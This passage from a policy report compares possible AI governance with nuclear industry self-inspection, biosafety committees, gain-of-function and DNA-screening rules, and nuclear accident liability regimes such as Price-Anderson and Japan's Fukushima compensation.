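There are reasonable replies to this objection. The inspectors could be permanent staff of a neutral body, bound to secrecy, although they would lack some of the current knowledge that INPO gets from borrowed employees. Developers could share reports of accidents and near misses, which usually reveal much less than descriptions of training methods would. INPO also survived the arrival of competition, since the utilities went on inspecting one another after many states began opening their electricity markets in the late 1990s. By then, however, the utilities had nearly twenty years of practice and an insurer that required membership, whereas AI developers would be starting while already competing hard with one another.

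Self-regulation can also violate antitrust law, because the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Common testing standards would probably be lawful, because they can make products better without limiting supply. An agreement to hold back models for six months, or to stop doing business with a company that failed an inspection, would be much riskier legally. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

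The government could remove much of this antitrust risk. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress could also write an exemption for safety agreements, but the leading developers might use it to protect themselves from competition, for example by setting inspection standards that only very large companies could afford.

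For that reason, a more promising model may be the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. The authority can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI equivalent would not depend on each developer's goodwill, and officials could stop it from turning into a cartel. But it would need an act of Congress and a government agency with enough expertise to supervise it.

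In 2025, California legislators considered a looser version, SB 813, which did not pass that year. It would have let the state approve several private bodies to certify AI models, and as introduced it gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Developers could have chosen among the certifiers, which would have given each certifier a reason to be lenient. INPO never had that problem because a utility that disliked its rating could not switch to another body.

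Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's task force, is working with the accord's signatories on shared industry standards, and Eastland reports that more companies may join. Auditors could measure companies against these standards. AI developers have no operating licence to lose, so for the standards to have anything like INPO's influence, companies that fail to meet them and keep operating would need to face some other penalty, such as losing government contracts or insurance.

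## Safety committees inside research institutions

INPO borrows inspectors from other nuclear companies, while in American biology the committees that review hazardous experiments consist mostly of people from the same university as the scientist proposing the work. The federal government sets the rules and can withdraw its funding, but it leaves most decisions about particular experiments to these committees. AI developers' internal safety boards do similar work under much less outside pressure.

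### From a moratorium to guidelines

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources. In the early 1970s, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread tumour genes to people, so Berg postponed the experiment. *Trust in Science*, which examines the episode, explains that researchers could not predict how recombinant DNA would behave. They worried most about cancer viruses, bacterial toxins and resistance to antibiotics.

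In April 1974, Berg and seven colleagues met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wrote an open letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could assess them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. Time's *DOOMSDAY* cites a precedent from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. In *DNA Biohazards*, a memo to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1974) praised the group's aims but warned that calling self-regulation unprecedented implied that scientists had been irresponsible until then.

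The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and journalists. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed that researchers should plan containment as part of an experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They described four levels of physical containment. They also recommended biological containment, which meant using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most research could then resume, but the most dangerous experiments stayed on hold.

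NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. It banned a few kinds of experiment, including any release of modified organisms into the environment. Tests over the next few years suggested that the danger was smaller than many had feared, so NIH repeatedly loosened the rules and exempted most routine work.

### How a committee reviews an experiment

The current guidelines sort microbes into four risk groups. Group 1 microbes do not make healthy adults ill, while group 4 microbes cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot treat. The risk group is the starting point for choosing one of four biosafety levels, but the planned change to the microbe can raise or lower the level.

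Suppose a university laboratory wants to add a gene for a glowing protein to the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The bacterium is in group 3, so the work would normally need a level 3 laboratory, with controlled airflow and two sets of doors. The lead scientist sends the plan to the university's institutional biosafety committee, which checks the proposed containment, the facilities and the staff's training. Work cannot start until the committee approves. If an accident later exposes someone to the bacterium, the university must tell NIH immediately.

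Other experiments need more approval or less:

| Experiment | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Most routine work with harmless laboratory strains | Nobody, because it is exempt |
| Other low-risk work | The committee, but the researcher can start on registering it |
| Most work with microbes that cause human disease | The committee, before work starts |
| Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin | The committee and NIH staff |
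| Giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally and that could make disease harder to control | The committee and the NIH director |

A committee has at least five members. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. NIH introduced this requirement in 1978 and added more members of the public to its national advisory committee the same year. The national committee debated the hardest cases in public, including early gene therapy trials in people, until NIH stopped sending it individual cases in 2019.

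### Cambridge's own review

Some people who lived near laboratories were not satisfied with the guidelines. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at the second-strictest containment level in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month halt to work at the two strictest levels, and later extended the halt.

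The city then gave the question to a review board of local residents who did not work on recombinant DNA. After hearing evidence from both sides for months, the board concluded in January 1977 that the research could go ahead with some extra precautions. The council made these precautions city law the following month. Unlike NIH's guidelines, the law applied to everyone working with recombinant DNA in Cambridge, whoever paid for the research. The biotechnology company Biogen still set up there a few years later.

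### Private firms and the Coordinated Framework

NIH can impose its guidelines nationally only as a condition of funding. A university that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply them to all its work in the field, including privately funded projects. A company without such money can ignore them. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 that would have applied the rules to everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them and none became law. NIH instead invited companies to register their work voluntarily and promised to protect their trade secrets. Companies largely complied, partly because they feared lawsuits and new legislation if something went wrong.

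By the mid-1980s, companies were ready to sell modified organisms and release them outdoors. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws and regulated products according to what they were, not how companies had made them. For example, the Department of Agriculture checks whether maize modified to kill insects could become a plant pest, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates the insecticide it produces, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees its safety as food. Courts still decided most questions of liability for damage.

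This avoided a long fight over a new law, but some products fit none of the old definitions. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture decided that it had no authority over a herbicide-resistant lawn grass, because the developer had used no material from a plant pest. A similar approach to AI would have the FDA regulate medical software and road safety regulators oversee cars, but it would do much less about a general-purpose model still in internal testing.

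### How the committees have performed

The evidence on biosafety committees is patchy, partly because outsiders had trouble seeing their records for decades. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group campaigning against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for minutes. Some had no record of ever meeting, and others refused or sent heavily censored documents. The group was looking for failures, and a committee with poor records may still oversee safe laboratories. However, any committee that never met could not have been reviewing research.

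The Sunshine Project also exposed a more serious failure at Texas A&M University, where a worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning equipment in 2006. Despite having a local safety committee and a legal duty to report the infection, the university did not tell federal authorities until the group's records requests revealed it the following year. Brucella was on the government's list of "select agents", dangerous microbes and toxins that nobody may possess without registering, whether or not they have federal funding. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped the university's work with select agents, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

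NIH has also punished individual scientists. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Italy and Israel without the approval of his university's committees. NIH took away some of his grants. A funder can thus punish conduct abroad that domestic regulators might not reach, though only after the event.

Outsiders can now check committees more easily. Since June 2025, NIH has published the names of committee members and expected institutions to post their minutes online, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the fifty-year-old guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend committee oversight from modified organisms to all biological hazards to human health in the laboratory, including natural microbes that cause disease, while reducing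 paperwork for low-risk research. The new rules would still bind only institutions with NIH funding, and NIH asked the public how to encourage others to comply. Comments closed in October, and the draft is still pending.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Biosafety committees mainly assess whether a laboratory can contain an experiment, and they are less suited to deciding whether anyone should do it. That question became urgent in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The results might help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but the altered virus could start a pandemic if it escaped or if someone else recreated it.

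In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review for research expected to create a potential pandemic pathogen. The funding agency decided which proposals to send to a federal panel, and it sent only a handful. NSABB (2023), a report by the government's biosecurity advisers, found that this system gave scientists and their institutions too small a role in identifying and overseeing such research.

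A broader policy published in May 2024 would have made institutions responsible for spotting risky projects early. Universities had prepared for it to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for potentially dangerous research of this kind and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, saw no practical reason for the delay, according to Reason (2025).

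The replacement finally appeared on July 20, 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers experiments that are likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Projects that might fall into this category go through several checks:

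1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could produce one of the seven outcomes.
2. If so, a university panel of at least five experts helps the scientist weigh the risks and benefits and plan changes to keep the work out of the banned category.
3. A single national review body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, on whether the changes are enough.
4. After funding, the university panel checks the project at least once a year. The scientist must stop and report within 24 hours if the work may have crossed the line.

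The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. A scientist or a whole institution can lose current funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding for a violation.

These penalties are much stronger than those in most of the earlier rules, but the policy is weaker on outside scrutiny. It only encourages universities to put local residents on their panels. The national body is supposed to be independent, yet the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. It does have to name its members and publish an annual report.

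Scientists disagree about the likely effect. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, worries that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. That supports Gronvall's concern, at least about the suspension. In late November, NIH was keeping these projects on hold until it had its own rules for applying the policy.

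The policy does not ban privately funded work. Universities with federal funding must report privately funded projects of this kind every year, but the policy only urges laboratories with no federal money to follow similar procedures. The select agent law still applies to those laboratories if they hold a listed microbe. The policy does not apply to purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. A scientist can therefore use AI to design a more dangerous virus without breaking the funding ban, and review begins when a proposal includes making the virus.

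### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can also order DNA from companies, which gives the seller another chance to catch misuse. Researchers showed the danger in 2002 by building poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how private groups responded by developing software that companies could use voluntarily to check orders. In 2024 the US government made its research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen orders, but it largely let those companies vouch for themselves.

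On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy on DNA screening. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse jobs that such a system has not authorised. Federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA from approved suppliers by July 13, 2027, and printing machines by October 11. The 2024 requirements apply until then.

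王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy but points out that someone could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. Gronvall worries about the DNA printers already in laboratories, because the policy covers only new ones. The larger gap is again in privately funded work, because suppliers can sell unscreened DNA to customers without federal funding, and companies that screen may lose business to those that don't. Scientists, technologists and former officials asked for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and bills in both houses of Congress would extend it to the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks such a law could also spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers would want to keep their American customers.

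### Developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. In May 2025 the company applied its third level to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. It tightened security against theft and added filters to block dangerous answers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to "high" and "critical" levels of capability, and Google DeepMind and Meta have similar policies.

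| | University biology under NIH's guidelines | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Graded risks with matching safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| When the grading happens | Mostly before the experiment | Mostly during and after training |
| Who writes the grades | NIH | The developer |
| Who reviews a case | A committee with at least two outsiders | Mainly employees and executives |
| Records open to the public | Members' names and minutes | The framework and selected test results |
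| Main penalty | Loss of research funding | Fines under state and EU law |

For technical reasons, AI projects are harder to grade in advance than biological ones. A biologist usually knows which microbe they are working with before altering it, while a developer may discover a dangerous ability only by testing a model that already exists. An AI committee would therefore need to approve large training runs and internal uses as well as releases, and to limit training and internal use until the tests were finished.

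AI developers can also change their own safety rules. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause training, whether or not competitors did the same, if its safeguards fell behind. Both companies can reasonably argue that stopping alone might only give the lead to a less careful developer. But a university biologist cannot move a microbe to a lower risk group just because a competing laboratory has done so.

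Two outsiders added to a developer's safety board would see the evidence before a decision and could object in minutes that the company had to publish, but employees could outvote them. METR saw some of Anthropic's evidence in 2026 but had no say in whether to train or release a model. OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee does have a say in those decisions, but most of its members also sit on the company's board.

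The funder's sanction is harder to copy. Many university laboratories could not survive five years without federal grants, whereas Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract. AI developers get most of their funding from investors, who could make it conditional on safety reviews but usually profit from a faster release. The new biology policies also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government and lets insiders sue on its behalf for a share of the money recovered. A similar clause in AI contracts could give employees a reason to report a false safety statement, though only at companies that sell to the government.

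### Whether Asilomar shows that self-governance works

People who want AI researchers to govern themselves often point to Asilomar. The scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, stopped work voluntarily, and had national rules within two years of their letter. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research. The rules also became looser as evidence accumulated, which is hard to do with a statute.

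Most of the feared hazards of recombinant DNA research turned out to be small, so careless safety committees would probably have had similar results to careful ones. This makes the good safety record weaker evidence that the committees worked. The pause in research was also short, and it came before there was much money to be made. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was founded in April 1976, after most of the pause had ended. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results, but the public learned of the experiment only months later.

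Critics also object to who set the agenda. The organisers of the 1975 meeting concentrated on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and human genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that the public in America and Germany was already debating human genetic engineering at the time. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to begin and end the pause. *CRISPR as agent* finds that the meeting's final statement also presents scientists as the people in control, since it uses "construct", "create" and related words nine times. Molecular biologists would probably have used those words anyway, so the guest list is better evidence for this criticism.

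The scientists also had interests of their own. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Black thought scientists who believed in that research should accept some risk. His argument is respectable, but others who would have borne some of the risk were not at the meeting to respond.

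Defenders reply that a narrow agenda let the participants agree in a few days, and that a debate about the future of human genetics might have produced no safety rules. They are probably right about the first meeting, but this is a poor reason to keep the agenda narrow for decades. AI developers' frameworks have a similar limit. They mostly cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, and do not address whether a company should build AGI.

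Cambridge is a better model for that wider question. Its residents listened to months of technical argument and allowed the research with conditions, although many scientists had feared that laypeople would panic and ban it. An AI developer could not fairly claim that outsiders can't do such a review, but it would have to show them much more than it now publishes.

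## Liability for nuclear accidents

Legislators decided who would pay for nuclear accidents before most reactors were built. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners insure one another and limits their total liability. Many other countries hold the company that runs the reactor solely liable.

### Why companies wanted a law

From 1954 American companies could own reactors, but they feared the lawsuits that might follow an accident. In March 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property. Insurers had never offered an American industry more than $15 million of liability cover. They formed a pool and raised $60 million for reactors, according to *SECY-21-0072* (Hanson, 2021), which contains a draft report to Congress by the NRC, the federal reactor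 regulator. The $60 million was less than 1% of the possible damage.

Suppliers had even more reason to stay away. A utility could hope for decades of income from a reactor, while a pump maker earned only the price of the pump and might face the same lawsuits. If every supplier had bought its own nuclear policy, they would have competed with the utilities for the little cover insurers were willing to sell. Industry representatives told Congress that a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that they would still have to withdraw unless Congress limited their liability. A company can consistently hold both positions if the expected return is too modest to justify even a very small risk of ruin.

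Under the 1957 Act, the owner of a large reactor bought $60 million of private insurance, the government promised up to $500 million more, and total liability was capped at the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with payments of up to $5 million from the owner of each large reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, these payments could provide $400 million. Private insurance then provided the other $160 million, so the federal guarantee for large reactors ended.

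### How the total reaches $16.3 billion

Since January 2024, the owner of each site with a large reactor has had to buy $500 million of liability insurance, up from $450 million, according to the American Nuclear Society. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess through retrospective premiums, which are due only after an accident and are capped at about $158 million per reactor. If claims and legal costs exceed the insurance and premiums combined, the owners owe a surcharge of up to 5%.

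According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in July 2025, 95 reactors took part in the scheme. Of these, 94 were operating and one, at San Onofre in California, had closed.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance at the site of the accident | One policy | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.0 million | $15.01 billion |
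| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

The total changes as reactors open and close, and the NRC adjusts the premium for inflation every five years, next in 2028.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the most an owner can owe in one year at $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion for the whole industry. At that rate, the owners would need nearly seven years to pay in full. If claims came in faster, the NRC would have to ask Congress for an advance or borrow from the Treasury with Congress's approval, and the owners would repay the money with interest.

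In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The NRC had recommended only ten years, mainly because companies were starting to build new kinds of reactor (Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021)). If the Act expired, only new reactors would be affected, because those already in the scheme keep their protection for as long as they run.

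### Channelling and proof

Suppose a defective valve causes a meltdown that contaminates a farm. The farmer can sue the utility, the valve maker or both. The utility's policy insures almost anyone who might be liable for the accident, apart from the federal government, so it pays even if the valve maker was entirely at fault. Lawyers call this economic channelling. The farmer doesn't have to find out which company can afford to pay, but the valve maker has little to fear from the claim, so liability gives it little reason to make better valves.

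Liability for a severe accident is in effect strict, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The Act (OpenJurist, *42 U.S.C. § 2210*) lets the NRC require insurance policies to waive several defences if the accident is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", roughly one with serious effects outside the site. Defendants then cannot argue that they were careful or that the victim was partly to blame. They also cannot object that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause.

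The NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify, because too little radiation had escaped. Whatever the size of the accident, victims must also prove that radiation caused their illness. This is difficult because a cancer may appear decades later and usually can't be distinguished from cancers with other causes. In 1996 a judge found too little evidence in ten test cases brought by people living near Three Mile Island and dismissed them. The litigation ended in 2003.

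A single federal court handles all the claims from an accident. If it finds that they may exceed the cap, insurers and other funders can pay out no more than 15% of the capped amount without its approval. This prevents the first claimants from using up money needed for people who fall ill later.

### Damage above the cap

If damage exceeds the cap, the Act commits Congress to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the president has 90 days to send Congress a plan, which may include a new tax on the industry. But one Congress cannot force a later one to spend money, so victims could not enforce this promise in court, and compensation above the cap would depend on politics after the disaster.

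The old federal guarantee still covers reactors under 100 megawatts. Their owners must buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the government pays the rest up to a total of $560 million. Congress has never adjusted that total for inflation. At the conversion rate in Hanson's draft, $560 million in 1957 was worth about $5.1 billion in 2019 dollars. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. The plant could generate as much power as a medium-sized conventional reactor, but a single policy of at most $74 million would cover all six, and their owner would owe no retrospective premiums. The NRC has been considering higher cover for such plants.

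The government still pays for accidents at its own nuclear sites, as it promised DuPont during the Second World War. The Energy Department indemnifies the contractors that run these sites for up to $16.6 billion per accident. It can fine contractors for safety violations, and employees who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face prosecution. A nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its fee.

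### The insurers' pool

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that began in 1956, writes all the liability policies for American power reactors. In 2019 it had 23 member companies, which had passed about a third of the risk to others, mostly to the mutual insurer that the utilities own. Each member takes a fixed share of the premiums and losses, and none has to cover another's share if that company fails.

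Ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents. American Nuclear Insurers' *About ANI* explains that without the exclusion, an insurer might have to pay claims from one disaster under thousands of home, car and business policies at once. With it, the insurer knows its maximum loss and can offer more cover through the nuclear insurance pool. A homeowner near a reactor therefore has to claim under the Price-Anderson system.

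The pool has had too few losses to base premiums on them, so its underwriters use their judgment about a reactor's type, size, containment and operating record, and about the people and property nearby. Size and location usually matter most. The pool's engineers also inspect the plants and recommend improvements. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, these inspections are separate from those of the NRC and INPO, the industry's own inspection body, and help the pool set premiums.

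In 2025 the owner of a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average for $500 million of cover. Much of that premium may be refunded, because the pool holds about three-quarters of each premium in reserve for ten years and then returns what the industry's claims have not used. In 2018 it returned 92% of the reserve from 2008. If it returned the same share of the 2025 reserve, the owner's final cost would be around $340,000, ignoring interest.

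Premiums this low give owners little financial reason to be careful. A large reactor sells roughly $1 million of electricity a day, so a one-day shutdown costs about as much as a year's insurance. The inspections may still find problems that others miss, but the NRC's power to close the plant is a far stronger incentive than a lower premium.

The pool's head of underwriting wrote in a letter that it was unlikely to insure the Energy Department's existing facilities (Palaia, 2021). Many of them have decades of contamination, so an insurer could not tell whether a new claim came from an old leak or a recent one. The pool was willing to consider insuring a new facility.

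### *Duke Power* and Three Mile Island

In the 1970s, environmental groups and people living near two planned reactor sites in the Carolinas challenged the cap, then still $560 million. To have a right to sue, they had to show that the Act was exposing them to harm. They did so by persuading the trial judge that Duke Power probably could not complete or run the plants without the Act. In 1977 the judge ruled the cap unconstitutional, partly because it treated victims of nuclear accidents worse than victims of other accidents.

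The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It held that Congress could reasonably limit liability to encourage private nuclear power. It considered the fund and Congress's promise of further help a "fair and reasonable substitute" for suing a utility that might soon run out of money. It also rejected the trial judge's finding that the cap encouraged carelessness, because the cap left the licensing rules unchanged and the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses.

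Three Mile Island melted down nine months later, and the utility did suffer the largest losses. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, while insurers paid about $71 million for the public's claims and legal costs. Those payments were well within the first layer of insurance, then $140 million, so other reactor owners paid nothing. The pool opened a claims office within 24 hours of the governor advising pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Its staff advanced living expenses without waiting for anyone to prove fault, and some families later sent back what they hadn't spent. The pool also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

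No American accident has drawn on the second layer. From 1957 to 2018 the pool paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents, including some payments under policies that the Act does not require. About $371 million of this went on legal and other expenses, mostly for ten class actions. Litigation has therefore been expensive even under a special liability law, though these figures are weak evidence of how the system would cope with a catastrophe.

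The Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability may not apply to every claim about radiation. In 2015 a federal appeals court let neighbours of Rocky Flats, a former nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, claim under state law for damage too slight to count as a "nuclear incident" as the Act defines it. The ruling was narrow, but insurers fear more such claims.

### Fukushima

Under a 1961 Japanese law, the operator of a nuclear plant is solely liable for an accident, whether or not it was at fault, and its liability has no cap. In March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO had only ¥120 billion (roughly $1.5 billion at the time) of financial security for the site. The law exempts operators when an exceptional natural disaster causes the accident, but the government refused to treat the tsunami as one.

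TEPCO could not pay, so in May 2011 it accepted government support. A new public body supplied the money, using contributions from Japan's nuclear utilities and up to ¥5 trillion (about $60 billion) in government bonds. In return, TEPCO agreed to cut costs, set no limit on compensation and cooperate with an independent panel examining its management. The government took a majority of TEPCO's voting shares in 2012 and has since roughly tripled the bond limit. TEPCO and the other utilities are repaying the money over decades, partly through customers' electricity bills.

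TEPCO has paid victims more than ¥10 trillion, over eighty times its original financial security. The victims did much better than they would have in an ordinary bankruptcy, and so did TEPCO's banks and bondholders, who avoided losses that creditors of a failed company would normally share. TEPCO's liability was unlimited in law, but taxpayers and electricity customers had to cover a large amount of it.

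Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi site, and managers put off building defences to study the question further. This is only one case, and weak regulation was also to blame, but it is evidence that removing a liability cap is not enough to make an operator careful.

The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Fukushima accident caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Hanson's draft gives a broader total of over $200 billion, which includes decontamination, replacement electricity and lost reputation. A similar accident in the United States could count as three incidents, one for each reactor. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability cap would then be $47.8 billion, about half of the $90 billion estimate.

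### The conventions and India's law

Two treaties set the pattern for nuclear liability in much of the world. The Paris Convention of 1960 mostly covers Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to any country. Both use legal channelling, so victims can claim only from the operator. The operator is liable without proof of fault and must carry insurance. It can recover money only from a supplier whose contract allows it or from a person who caused the damage deliberately. Normally, only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims.

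Under the revised Paris rules, in force since 2022, an operator's liability must be at least €700 million, and public money brings the total compensation available to €1.5 billion in countries that have also joined a supplementary treaty. Governments can set a higher limit or leave liability unlimited, as Germany does. The treaties protect only people in countries that have joined the relevant treaties. The Soviet Union belonged to neither in 1986, and it paid foreign farmers nothing for their losses from Chernobyl.

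A newer convention, in force since 2015, allows the United States to keep economic channelling. It would add only about $57 million for an American accident.

India chose differently because of Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984 and the company settled for $470 million. India's 2010 nuclear liability law made the operator liable to victims for up to ₹15 billion, about $160 million, and provided some government money above that. But the operator could recover its payments from a supplier that had provided defective equipment or substandard services. Another clause preserved claims under other laws, and suppliers feared that victims would use it to sue them directly, with no cap on liability.

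| | Whom victims can sue | Limit on the operator's liability | When the operator can recover from a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anyone responsible, but the operator's cover pays | About $16.3 billion, shared across the industry | Not for the public's claims, since the same policy insures the supplier |
| Paris and Vienna conventions | The operator | A minimum that countries can raise or leave open | If a contract allows it |
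| Japan | The operator | None | If a contract allows it |
| India, 2010 to 2025 | The operator, and perhaps suppliers under other laws | ₹15 billion | If equipment was defective or services were substandard |

India's liability law let operators recover from suppliers for defects. This was sensible in principle, since the company that designs a reactor can often prevent a defect more cheaply than the company that runs it. American companies would not sell reactors on these terms, and no Western supplier began building one in India while the law was in force. High prices and Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017 also contributed. Russia continued to build reactors there under an older agreement. India repealed the law in December 2025, and its replacement lets operators recover from suppliers for defects only if a contract provides for it.

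The difference between legal and economic channelling still causes disputes. Japan agreed in March 2026 to help fund $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. By July it was refusing to release the money without a written guarantee that its state-backed lenders would not be liable for an accident, Nuclear Engineering International reported, citing the Financial Times. American officials replied that the project's structure already protected the lenders. The Act partly supports them, because its cover and cap extend to anyone liable for an accident. But the lenders might still have to defend themselves in an American court, whereas under Japanese law the victims could sue only the operator.

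### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics object that the cap spares reactor owners the full cost of a disaster. It works like free insurance for damage above $16.3 billion, so nuclear electricity looks cheaper than it is. Estimates of this subsidy vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. For a large reactor, these estimates range from roughly 8 cents to $2.80 per megawatt-hour, while wholesale electricity often sells for $40 or more.

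A rough calculation shows why they differ so much. Hanson's draft puts the chance of reactor core damage at 5% over ten years, evidently for all American reactors together. If one in ten such accidents were as bad as Fukushima and cost $200 billion, the expected damage above the cap would be about $92 million a year, or $1 million per reactor. If every one were that bad, it would be $10 million per reactor. There have been too few meltdowns to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

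Defenders of the Act reply that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If a utility with $10 billion in assets and one reactor caused $100 billion of damage to the public, victims could get at most $10 billion without the Act or any insurance. Under the Act they would get up to $16.3 billion, mostly from other reactor owners. This is a good answer to the critics on compensation.

The Act provides weak deterrence. Under it, the same utility would lose only its own retrospective premium, at most $166 million, rather than up to $10 billion. Like a judgment-proof firm, the industry would also save nothing from a precaution that made an accident smaller but left the damage above the cap. A utility has other reasons for care, including its licence and the value of the reactor, and other owners have a reason to watch it because they would pay most of the bill. These incentives probably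 matter more than liability for most accidents, but they do little to make an owner consider how much worse the worst accident could be for the public.

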